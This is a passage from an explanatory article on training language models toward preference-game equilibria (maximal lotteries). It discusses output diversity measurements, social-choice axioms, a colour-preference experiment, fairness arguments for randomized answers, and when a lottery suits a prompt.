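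**Caching answers** weakens the equilibrium's guarantee. Suppose a server draws one answer from the unregularized equilibrium, stores it and gives it to everyone who sends the same prompt. An opponent who must commit before the draw still wins at most half the time on average. But an opponent who looks up the stored answer and plays the response that beats it wins 64.5% of the time on average. Users' outcomes are also correlated, because they all get the same answer.

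A **fixed seed** (the number that starts a random generator) has the same effect as a cache if every request uses it. If the server picks a new random seed for each request, it samples normally. If each user's account has its own seed, each user sees one consistent answer, the population gets roughly the intended mixture, and the guarantee holds against opponents who can't predict the seeds.

### Measuring variety of substance

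To separate differences in substance from differences in wording, researchers group repeated samples by the answer they give and measure how widely the samples are spread across the groups. The hard part is deciding which responses count as the same answer.

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two responses as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. They labeled 1,100 pairs by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of the other 100. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) makes the rule depend on the kind of task, since a difference that matters in one task may not matter in another.

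A count of groups ignores how common each one is. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) uses the effective number of groups, which is the exponential of the entropy across them. An effective number of 3 means as much variety as three equally common groups. The earlier policy that splits 80% to 20% between two positions has an effective number of about 1.6. The regularized equilibrium in the table has an effective number of about 2.6 at temperature 1 and 2.2 at temperature 0.5.

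### How varied are real models?

Zhang and colleagues drew ten responses per prompt from each of 20 models at temperature 1. On average, GPT-4o gave 2.9 distinct answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8, while Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model, gave 6.7. Small differences at the low end mean little, because a classifier that wrongly separated 21% of equivalent pairs would count about 2 distinct answers even if all ten were equivalent.

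Those models are now old, but *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) covers current ones. Parikh asked 105 models 96 questions such as "Name a tree", eight times each, at a requested temperature of 1 and with instructions to reply in one word. One-word answers leave almost no room for paraphrase, so any two can be compared by exact match. GPT-6 Astra gave about 1.6 distinct answers in eight tries, Claude Opus 5.5 about 1.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 about 1.2. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, gave about 5.

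A model whose answers vary little may still be close to a regularized equilibrium. When people barely prefer one response to another, as when a model is asked to name a tree, the equilibrium stays close to the reference model μ. The model's variety should therefore be compared with that of μ, which outsiders can do only for open models. Parikh sampled the OLMo 3.1 32B model at each stage of its training. The entropy of its answers fell from 3.19 to 1.35 after supervised fine-tuning on example responses, then to 1.15 after DPO and 1.09 after reinforcement learning. Most of the narrowing happened before preference training began, though some of that early drop came from learning to answer questions at all. A preference game that used the fine-tuned model as μ would start from an already narrow distribution.

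Evidence on longer responses is harder to interpret. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They converted the responses into vectors that represent meaning and measured their similarity. For the 25 models in their main results, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

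Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this threshold is too low, because between 20% and 32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also exceeded it. The original study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some repetition probably remains after this correction. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and found that 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. Among responses that offered a single metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was only 1.86, even with many models pooled.

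*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that a model's outputs can be either less or more varied than the data they should match, depending on the model and the dataset.

### Do decoding settings change this in practice?

Raising the temperature seems to help only modestly. Jiang and colleagues repeated their test at temperature 2 with min-p sampling, which discards tokens that are improbable compared with the most likely one, and report that 61.2% of response pairs still exceeded a similarity of 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p may not increase diversity, and they found that changing the prompt did increase it. But a prompt can also shift a model from one favorite to another. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, the number of different answers rose from 4 to 12, but 44% were durian.

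Lowering the temperature has a large effect on models that sample widely. Lowering the requested temperature to 0 made the answers of WizardLM-2, an open model, on average about four times as common among the other models' answers. Its unusual answers came mostly from sampling, and greedy decoding removed them.

Many services don't seem to apply the temperature setting. In Parikh's test, the answers of 58 of the 105 models became less varied at temperature 0. The other 47, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, showed no clear change. Some of the 47 may still have applied it, because Parikh required the share of distinct answers over four runs to fall by at least 0.05, and a model that almost always repeats itself has little room to fall. Even so, users can't assume that requesting a temperature of 1 gives them plain sampling from π. Zhang and colleagues also note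 that most services default to a lower temperature or to top-p.

Reasoning and output format also affect a model's answers. Parikh compared 25 models with their reasoning on and off, and 22 gave more conventional answers at their default reasoning setting. When a model writes out reasoning first, the probability of an answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could lead to it, so a temperature applied to the reasoning also changes the answers. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) finds that models give less varied answers in a machine-readable format such as JSON than in ordinary prose. A mixture that developers measure in a chat window may therefore be narrower when software calls the same model.

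### Is any deployed system trained this way?

The published experiments on preference games don't show that any deployed system was trained to such an equilibrium. They used research models, such as the summarizer that Munos and colleagues trained and the chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters in the MPO and INPO experiments. A company could have used one of these methods in a product without saying so, since commercial developers seldom publish their full training recipes.

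Even if a company says it trains by self-play, training may not have reached the equilibrium. The straight-line test described earlier could show that it did, but it requires each response's probability under both the deployed model and its reference. For a closed model, probably only the developer has both.

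## When is a lottery better than a single best response?

A lottery over responses makes most sense when no single response beats all the others and every response the lottery might return is acceptable. The best argument for a lottery comes from voting theory, where only a randomized rule can meet certain reasonable requirements. But those requirements concern a whole population, and a person who asks a deployed model a question gets just one draw.

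### The voting rule behind the equilibrium

Germain Kreweras described a version of the unregularized equilibrium as a voting rule in 1965. Peter Fishburn independently proposed the same rule in 1984 and studied it in more detail, according to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015). Each voter ranks the options, and the margin of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. The rule picks a maximal lottery, which is a probability distribution over the options whose average margin against every option is zero or more. Dividing a margin by the number of voters gives 2P(x ≻ y) − 1, so a maximal lottery wins at least half the time against every response.

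Kreweras's version uses only which option won each comparison, not the size of the majority. For the earlier population, split 45%, 30% and 25%, it gives each of the three responses probability 1/3, while Fishburn's version gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The preference game uses the sizes of the majorities, so its solution is the one Fishburn's version gives.

Voting theorists compare rules by the axioms they satisfy. Maximal lotteries give all the probability to a Condorcet winner when there is one (Condorcet consistency). *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) proves that, under mild technical conditions, maximal lotteries are also the only rule that satisfies both population consistency and composition consistency. Population consistency means that if two groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the combined group chooses it too. Composition consistency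 applies to clones, which are options that every voter ranks next to one another. Adding clones of an option must not change the probabilities of the other options (clone consistency), and the clones must share their total probability in the proportions they would get in a vote among themselves.

For a language model, these properties mean that if comparisons from annotators in two countries would separately lead to the same policy, pooling them should lead to that policy too. They also mean that an answer shouldn't gain or lose support because the model has many similar versions of it.

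Brandl and Brandt prove that no rule that names winners without assigning them probabilities can be both population-consistent and clone-consistent. Developers who want a single best response must therefore give up one of the two, which could be a reasonable choice. For example, ranked pairs, a voting rule without lotteries, is Condorcet-consistent and clone-consistent, and lacks only population consistency.

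Another axiom, participation, requires that no group can get a result it prefers by abstaining. Without it, some annotators could get a model they liked better by withholding their judgments. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that a rule that always picks one option can't satisfy both participation and Condorcet consistency. Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer proved in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015) that maximal lotteries satisfy both.

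### A way around Arrow's theorem

In 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved that any method of ranking three or more options for a society must be a dictatorship if it meets two modest conditions. Pareto optimality requires society to prefer x to y if everyone does. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires society's preference between x and y to depend only on how individuals compare those two.

Brandl and Brandt (2017) avoid the dictatorship in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* by letting society choose lotteries and allowing its preferences to be cyclic. They find that exactly one method then meets both conditions and treats everyone equally. Under this method, society prefers lottery p to lottery q if a random person, comparing one draw from each, is more likely to prefer the draw from p. The lotteries society likes best are the maximal lotteries.

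Independence here applies to how society compares two lotteries, not to the probabilities in the solution, which can change when a response is removed. In the 0.8 cycle, A and B each get probability 1/3, but removing C gives A probability 1.

The theorem also relies on the assumption that a person prefers whichever lottery is more likely to return the better response. Someone who ranks four responses A, B, C, D must then be indifferent between getting C for certain and an even chance of A or D. That might be reasonable if D is merely dull, but not if D is dangerous. Expected utility theory lets people take into account how bad D is. Brandl and Brandt also show that, under that theory, a method that treats everyone equally can meet Arrow's conditions only if each person sorts the options into just two classes, in which case the method is approval voting.

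### Which properties survive a positive τ?

These results concern the game without a penalty. The KL penalty preserves some of the properties and breaks others.

| Property | What it requires | With positive τ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Condorcet consistency | A Condorcet winner gets all the probability | Fails |
| Pareto optimality | Society prefers what everyone prefers | Fails |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Only preferences over the responses in two lotteries affect how society compares them | Holds for a fixed μ |
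| Population consistency | Two groups with the same solution keep it when they merge | Holds for a fixed τ and μ |
| Clone consistency | Adding clones leaves other responses' probabilities unchanged | Holds if people are indifferent among the clones and μ gives them the same total as before |
| Composition consistency | Clones also share their total as they would in a vote of their own | Generally fails |
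| Participation | No group gains by staying away | Holds only if the payoff includes the penalty |

Pareto optimality fails when the reference μ rarely produces a popular response. Suppose everyone prefers A to B, but μ gives A a probability of 0.001. At τ = 0.1, A's equilibrium probability is only 0.13.

Population consistency still holds because P enters the fixed-point equation linearly. If the same π solves the equation for two groups, it also solves the equation for the merged group, which is the average of the two groups' equations weighted by group size.

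Let w be the total equilibrium probability of a group of clones, q the way the equilibrium divides w among them, and m the way μ divides its own total. The clones all do equally well against any response outside the group, so only comparisons within it can make q differ from m. A clone is compared with a member of the group only with probability w, so q is the equilibrium of the game restricted to the clones, with penalty τ/w instead of τ. Summing the fixed-point equation over the group shows that the clones together act like one response whose reference probability is their total under μ multiplied by exp(−KL(q, m)). Preferences among the clones that move q away from m therefore reduce the whole group's probability.

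For example, suppose people are evenly split between answers a and b, and μ gives each probability 0.5. Suppose we then add a clone of b that only a third of people prefer to b, and μ divides b's half equally between the two. At τ = 0.1, the equilibrium probability of a rises from 0.50 to 0.52. As τ approaches zero, it rises to 2/3, even though people's preferences about a haven't changed.

The proof of participation by Brandl and colleagues extends to the game with a penalty. Let π be the equilibrium when everyone votes and π' the equilibrium when a group S stays away, and let K and K' be their divergences from μ. The equilibrium guarantee implies that, for the whole population,

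P_all(π ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 + τ(K − K').

The same guarantee for π' among the remaining voters, rearranged, is

P_rest(π ≻ π') ≤ 1/2 + τ(K − K').

The first win rate is a weighted average of the group's and the remaining voters', so the group's win rate must satisfy

P_S(π ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 + τ(K − K').

With no penalty, the group prefers the result of voting at least half the time. With a penalty, it may prefer that result less than half the time if its votes bring the policy closer to μ. Suppose 81 of 90 people prefer the first of two responses, then ten more people join and six of them prefer it. The majority falls from 90% to 87%. At τ = 0.25 with a uniform reference, the first response's probability falls from 0.83 to 0.81, although most of the newcomers wanted it to rise. The newcomers are more divided than the others and the policy now reflects that, so this isn't obviously a defect.

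### What happened when researchers trained a model on colors

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) tested reward training and a preference game on simulated populations. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and one prompt asking for its favorite color. For each of the 2,048 comparisons in a dataset, they drew two colors at random, drew a simulated person, and recorded that person's choice. They trained one copy of the model to maximize a reward model's scores and another by Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which approximates a maximal lottery.

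In one population, 40% of people rank the colors red, green, blue, and the other 60% rank them blue, red, green. Blue is therefore the Condorcet winner. SPO produced a model that almost always answered blue, while reward training produced one that almost always answered red.

The Borda count, which gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option, explains the red result. Red gets seven points, because all five people prefer it to green and two prefer it to blue. Blue gets six, because three people prefer it to both other colors. Green gets two, because two people prefer it to blue. Red wins because nobody ranks it last, while two people rank blue last.

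Reward training follows this count because a fitted reward model reproduces average win rates. If developers compare each pair of colors equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model scores red about 0.31 higher than blue. It predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, although 60% prefer blue. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed green, reward training switched to blue, while SPO's answer stayed the same.

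A strong KL penalty produces the red result in the preference game too. When τ is large, a response's equilibrium probability depends mainly on its win rate against μ. If μ is uniform, those win rates rank the colors in the same order as the Borda count. The fixed-point equation gives red more probability than blue when τ is above about 0.43. At τ = 0.1, blue has probability 0.64 and red 0.31. SPO's answer of almost pure blue is therefore consistent with the game's equilibrium under a weak penalty.

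In a second population, the three colors formed a cycle with equal majorities. SPO returned each color about a third of the time, while reward training settled on green. All three colors have the same Borda count, so small random differences in sampling and training can determine which one gets the highest reward. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that a KL penalty or early stopping would have reduced the collapse onto one color by keeping the model closer to its starting point.

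The experiments show that a small model can learn the solution of a three-option game from clean, simulated choices. They don't test whether users are better off with a lottery.

### What does one user get from the guarantee?

The 50% guarantee against a rival policy is an average over sampled responses. Munos and colleagues describe the equilibrium as a policy that consistently produces preferred responses, but in the 0.8 cycle, every response it returns would lose to some other response 80% of the time. A user sees one of those responses, usually without another to compare it with.

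The guarantee is more useful to a developer who must choose one policy for everyone, because people will prefer any proposed replacement's responses in at most half of comparisons. The policy may still give bad answers.

The Condorcet paradox shows how a lottery changes what users get. Persons 1, 2 and 3 rank three responses ABC, BCA and CAB, from best to worst. If the model always answers A, person 1 gets their first choice, person 3 their second and person 2 their last. If the model instead draws each response with probability 1/3, each person is equally likely to get their first, second or last choice.

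The lottery is fairer before the draw because all three people have the same prospects. But it doesn't give more people what they want, since under either policy, on average, one person in three gets their first choice and one in three gets their last. Someone who gets their last choice may take little comfort from having had an equal chance.

A lottery affects one person who asks repeatedly differently from many people who each ask once. Someone who asks for five drafts of a poem has an 87% chance of seeing their favorite if it appears a third of the time, and they can keep that draft. If the same person asks five times whether to take a job, the changing advice may confuse them or let them stop once they hear what they hoped for. When many people each ask once, each person sees only one of the varied responses and may mistake it for the model's settled view.

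### Does fairness require a lottery?

The philosopher John Broome gave an influential argument for lotteries in 1990. A person has a claim to a good if they are owed it as a matter of fairness. When several people have claims to something that only one can have, giving it to the person with the strongest claim overrides the other claims. A chance of getting it is a partial substitute, which Broome calls "surrogate satisfaction". Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, turn his argument into two conditions, that people with stronger claims must get a greater chance and that people with weaker claims must get some chance.

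Maximal lotteries don't meet these conditions if each response's claim is the share of people who rank it first. A response that 49% of people prefer to its only rival has no chance of being chosen. In the population split 45%, 30% and 25%, the response with the second-largest support has the smallest chance.

A different voting rule, random dictatorship, does meet them. It draws a person at random and returns that person's favorite, so the three responses get probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. But an opponent that always gives the first response would beat this policy 55% of the time, so the argument from claims supports a different lottery from the one with the 50% guarantee. Random dictatorship also isn't composition-consistent, because only people who rank a group of clones first affect how the group's probability is divided.

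Broome's argument also depends on scarcity, and answers usually aren't scarce. The model can give answer A to one user and still give answer B to the next. Users compete only in the sense that the developer chooses one policy for all of them.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when claims differ greatly. Jain and colleagues illustrate this with two patients who need the same kidney, one with a 99% chance of survival and the other with a 1% chance. To address the objection, Jain and colleagues hold a lottery only among people near the cutoff. In their main simulation, they gave half of the places to the strongest claimants and allocated the rest by lottery among the next strongest. This reduced the share of places going to people who would benefit by less than 5 percentage points.

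For a language model, Jain and colleagues' strongest argument for a lottery concerns repeated decisions. If many employers screen applicants with the same deterministic system, the same people may be rejected everywhere. Jain and colleagues cite a report that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 use one hiring vendor. In their simulations with more than two employers, randomizing lowered expected benefit by 2 percentage points and led to a drop of more than 20% in the share of people whom every employer rejected.

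This argument applies directly when a model's answers distribute something scarce. If millions of people ask a model to recommend one restaurant or plumber, a single best answer sends them all to the same business. A lottery would share the customers among businesses of similar quality, so a slight error in the model's ranking wouldn't make the same business lose every time. The argument applies much less to a question about history.

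### How rare can a bad answer become?

A lottery can return a response that almost nobody wants. In the fixed-point equation, neither the win rate P(y ≻ π) nor the divergence KL(π, μ) can be negative, so

π(y) ≥ μ(y) exp(−1/(2τ)).

At τ = 0.1, a response can be at most about 148 times rarer at equilibrium than under the reference. A harmful reply with a reference probability of 0.001 therefore keeps a probability of at least about 6.7 in a million. If users sent that prompt ten million times, the model would return the harmful reply at least about 67 times on average.

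The minimum probability falls quickly as the penalty weakens. At τ = 0.05, the harmful reply could appear as rarely as once in 22 million draws, and at τ = 0.008 the minimum is too small to matter. But a response gets close to the minimum only if it loses almost every comparison. If it wins 10% of its comparisons, its probability at τ = 0.1 is at least 18 in a million.

The preference function also measures how many people reject a response, not how much harm it would do. A reply that everyone finds slightly clumsy can have the same win rate as one that everyone finds dangerous, so the game reduces their probabilities by the same factor. A policy that always gives one carefully checked response avoids this problem.

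Developers can keep the lottery and filter out harmful replies before users see them, provided the filter recognizes them. As with top-p truncation, removing a 7-in-a-million reply would hardly affect the guarantee. Safety training before the preference game can also help, because reducing a harmful reply's probability in the reference model reduces its minimum probability in the lottery by the same factor.

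*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* addresses a related problem, which is that an average win rate can hide consistent losses to some rivals. Suppose one response beats every rival half the time, while another always beats half of its rivals and always loses to the rest. Both have an average win rate of 50%. If we count only the half of the rivals against which each response does worst, the first scores 0.5 and the second scores zero. The paper's risk-sensitive games use measures like this and can also give extra weight to the annotator groups or prompts on which a policy does worst.

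The paper reports that these policies scored better on safety, including on held-out kinds of harm, with no statistically significant loss in overall win rate. This is encouraging for developers who care about rare failures, but risk adjustment doesn't remove the minimum probability. A risk-adjusted win rate still lies between zero and one, so the equilibrium can reduce a response's probability by at most a factor of exp(1/τ). At τ = 0.1 that is about 22,000, compared with 148 in the ordinary game.

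### Can one answer replace the lottery?

A model can often write an answer that sets out several views. Suppose the three people in the Condorcet paradox each have such an answer, D, as their second choice. Their rankings are A > D > B > C for person 1, B > D > C > A for person 2, and C > D > A > B for person 3. A two-to-one majority prefers D to each of the other answers. D is therefore the Condorcet winner even though it is nobody's favorite, and without a KL penalty the model would always return it.

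The lottery over A, B and C was therefore the solution only because the list of responses left out D. A reference model that rarely produces D could have a similar effect. If μ gives D probability 0.01 and divides the rest equally among A, B and C, D's equilibrium probability is 98% at τ = 0.02 but only 5% at τ = 0.1. Developers who see a mixed equilibrium on an opinion question should check whether the model ever produces a balanced answer before they conclude that people's preferences require a lottery.

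In an example from Brandl and Brandt's paper on Arrow's theorem, one hundred delegates must choose among four budgets, and their majorities form a cycle. The maximal lottery gives the budgets probabilities of 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 and 0. Instead of drawing one budget at random, the delegates can average the budgets using these probabilities as weights, which gives 25.0% to education, 26.7% to transportation, 30.0% to health and 18.3% to the military. Similarly, a long answer can divide its space among several views. This works less well when the parts conflict or are too short to be useful, and Brandl and Brandt note that their assumptions don't allow for such effects.

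A clarifying question is sometimes better than a lottery. If people disagree because they want different things, asking which they want turns an ambiguous prompt into several clear ones, each of which may have a Condorcet winner. But the question is also a response in the preference game, and annotators who see only one exchange may mark it down for not answering. Developers may need to collect preferences over whole conversations for training to favor it.

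Personalization would serve the three people in the paradox better than any shared policy. A model that knew their rankings could always give each person their first choice, while the lottery does so only a third of the time. But personalization needs information that users may not want to share, and it can lead the model to tell people what they already believe. Matching users' preferences is reasonable when the model is suggesting a recipe, but it works poorly for factual questions, such as those about a vaccine.

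### Which prompts suit a lottery?

On a factual question, a lottery mostly adds errors. If a model is 70% confident in one of two answers and its confidence is accurate, always giving that answer is right 70% of the time. Drawing the answers with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 is right only 58% of the time. The model should state its uncertainty in the answer rather than express it by randomizing. A preference cycle among factual answers more likely means that people are judging style, or don't know the answer, than that the model should give each answer some of the time.

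Opinion questions are better candidates for a lottery, but usually only when the format leaves no room for a balanced answer. A user who asks for one baby name, one opening line or one debate topic can't be given a blend of suggestions. Any of several suggestions may be acceptable, and variety across users has some value of its own, so a lottery does little harm. A maximal lottery also has the advantage that adding near-copies of one suggestion doesn't change the chances of the others.

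The case for a lottery is weakest when a bad answer could do serious harm. Two people with the same symptoms shouldn't get different advice because of a random draw, and having had an equal chance of the better advice won't satisfy the one who got the worse. Jain and colleagues make a similar exception for criminal justice, where each defendant is entitled to a correct verdict and isn't competing with other defendants for it. A person asking about a drug dose is likewise entitled to a correct answer and isn't competing with other users for it.
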